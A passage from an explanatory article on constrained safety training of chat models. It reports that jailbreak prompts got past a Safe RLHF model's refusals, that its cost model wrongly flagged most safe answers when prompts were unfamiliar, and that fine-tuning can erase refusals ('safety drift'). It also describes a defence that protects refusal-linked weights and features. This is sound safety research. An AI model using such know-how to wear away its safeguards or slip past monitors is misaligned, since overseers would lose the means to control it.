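A constrained model can do well on one set of unfamiliar prompts and badly on another. Pandit and colleagues tested a Safe RLHF model on XSTest, a benchmark that mixes harmful requests with harmless ones containing alarming words. Human reviewers judged that it handled 400 of the 450 prompts correctly, answering 221 harmless ones and refusing 179 harmful ones. But Pandit and colleagues' cost model rated 98 of the same model's answers to the 120 jailbreak prompts described earlier as unsafe.

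The two results come from different judges, so they aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large. One plausible reason is that the harmful requests in XSTest are open, like those in many ordinary safety-training prompts, while jailbreak prompts disguise the request. The red-team rounds of Safe RLHF help mainly against attacks similar to those found during the rounds.

Neither result shows how much Safe RLHF improved on its starting model, because the counts don't include an unconstrained model. Hounie and colleagues did include one when they tested pointwise constraints, and the share of harmless answers rose from 30% to 97%, but their prompts resembled the training data.

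#### When the cost model fails instead

Distribution shift can also affect the cost model that measures the constraint. Pandit and colleagues collected the Safe RLHF model's answers to 1,000 prompts from their own test set, which includes role-play and indirect requests. Safe RLHF's cost model classified only 94 of the answers as safe, but human reviewers confirmed that at least 714 were.

The cost model must therefore have wrongly flagged at least 628 safe answers. In one of Pandit and colleagues' examples, it rated a refusal as unsafe, apparently because the refusal contained the words "dangerous" and "unethical". A company that monitored its constraint with this cost model would probably conclude that the chat model had become very harmful, even though most of its answers were safe.

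This error rate is surprisingly high, given that Dai and colleagues found the cost model about 86% accurate on their own test data. The unfamiliar prompts may explain the difference, or Pandit and colleagues may have applied the model or chosen its cut-off differently. Either way, a company should have people label some deployment answers before it interprets a change in the average cost.

The tests in this part used individual English prompts, so they provide no evidence about whether a constraint still holds in another language, in a long conversation, or when the model acts as an agent instead of answering questions. Zhang and colleagues argue that safety methods for chat models don't transfer directly to robots, because harmful intentions in a text are very different from physical hazards in a room. They trained their robots on physical costs from the start, so their results don't show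 how much safety training for chat would have helped.

### What happens when the weights change?

None of these tests changes the trained model's weights. If a company or its customer fine-tunes the model for a new task, the result is a different model, and the original guarantee no longer applies even if users send the same prompts. The evidence about this problem is indirect because it comes from chat models whose developers are not known to have used Lagrangian constraints.

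A few passes through new training data can erase a model's refusals even when the data are completely harmless, according to earlier findings cited in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The paper, by a different group from the one that developed RePO, calls this loss "safety drift" and traces it through a single layer of the network.

A layer multiplies its input h by a matrix of weights W and then applies a simple function. Ignoring that function, if fine-tuning changes the weights by ΔW and the input by Δh, the output changes by approximately

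W · Δh + ΔW · h

If a single weight rises from 2 to 2.1 and its input rises from 1 to 1.2, the formula gives a change in their product of 2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.5. The exact change is 0.52. The change in the input contributes 0.4 of the 0.5.

Peng and colleagues conclude that a developer must restrict changes to both the weights and the internal activations, which are the numbers that pass between layers. The formula shows why protecting only some weights isn't enough, but it doesn't show that a tight enough limit on changes to all of them would fail. For a given prompt, a layer's input depends only on the weights of earlier layers, so if no weights changed, the activations couldn't change either.

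#### Protecting refusals during fine-tuning

The method protects one weight matrix in each layer. It records the inputs to that matrix while the original model refuses a set of harmful prompts, then removes any part of a weight update that would change the matrix's output for those inputs.

For example, suppose a layer has two inputs, and the second is always zero when the model refuses the recorded prompts. Fine-tuning would raise the first weight by 0.3 and the second by 0.5. The method blocks the first change and allows the second. For a recorded prompt with inputs (2, 0), the output stays the same instead of rising by 0.6. But for a new harmful prompt with inputs (2, 1), the output still rises by 0.5.

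The protection is therefore strongest for prompts whose activations resemble those of the recorded prompts. Even a recorded prompt can lose it if fine-tuning alters earlier layers and so changes the prompt's input to a later layer, for example from (2, 0) to (2, 1). For this reason, Peng and colleagues also penalize changes to the internal features associated with refusals. They identify these features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into a small number of more interpretable parts.

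The method was tested on four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using tasks such as classifying film reviews, solving maths problems and answering medical questions. It reportedly led to consistently less harmful behaviour than the other defences tested, even when much of the fine-tuning data was harmful, with little loss of accuracy on the new tasks.

The penalty on activations has a fixed weight, so the method doesn't set a limit on how much safety the model may lose. Entesari and Fazlyab's chance-constrained fine-tuning sets one, but only for a fixed set of safe answers. With either method, the company would have to repeat its release test on the fine-tuned model to check whether the harm rate is still within the original limit.
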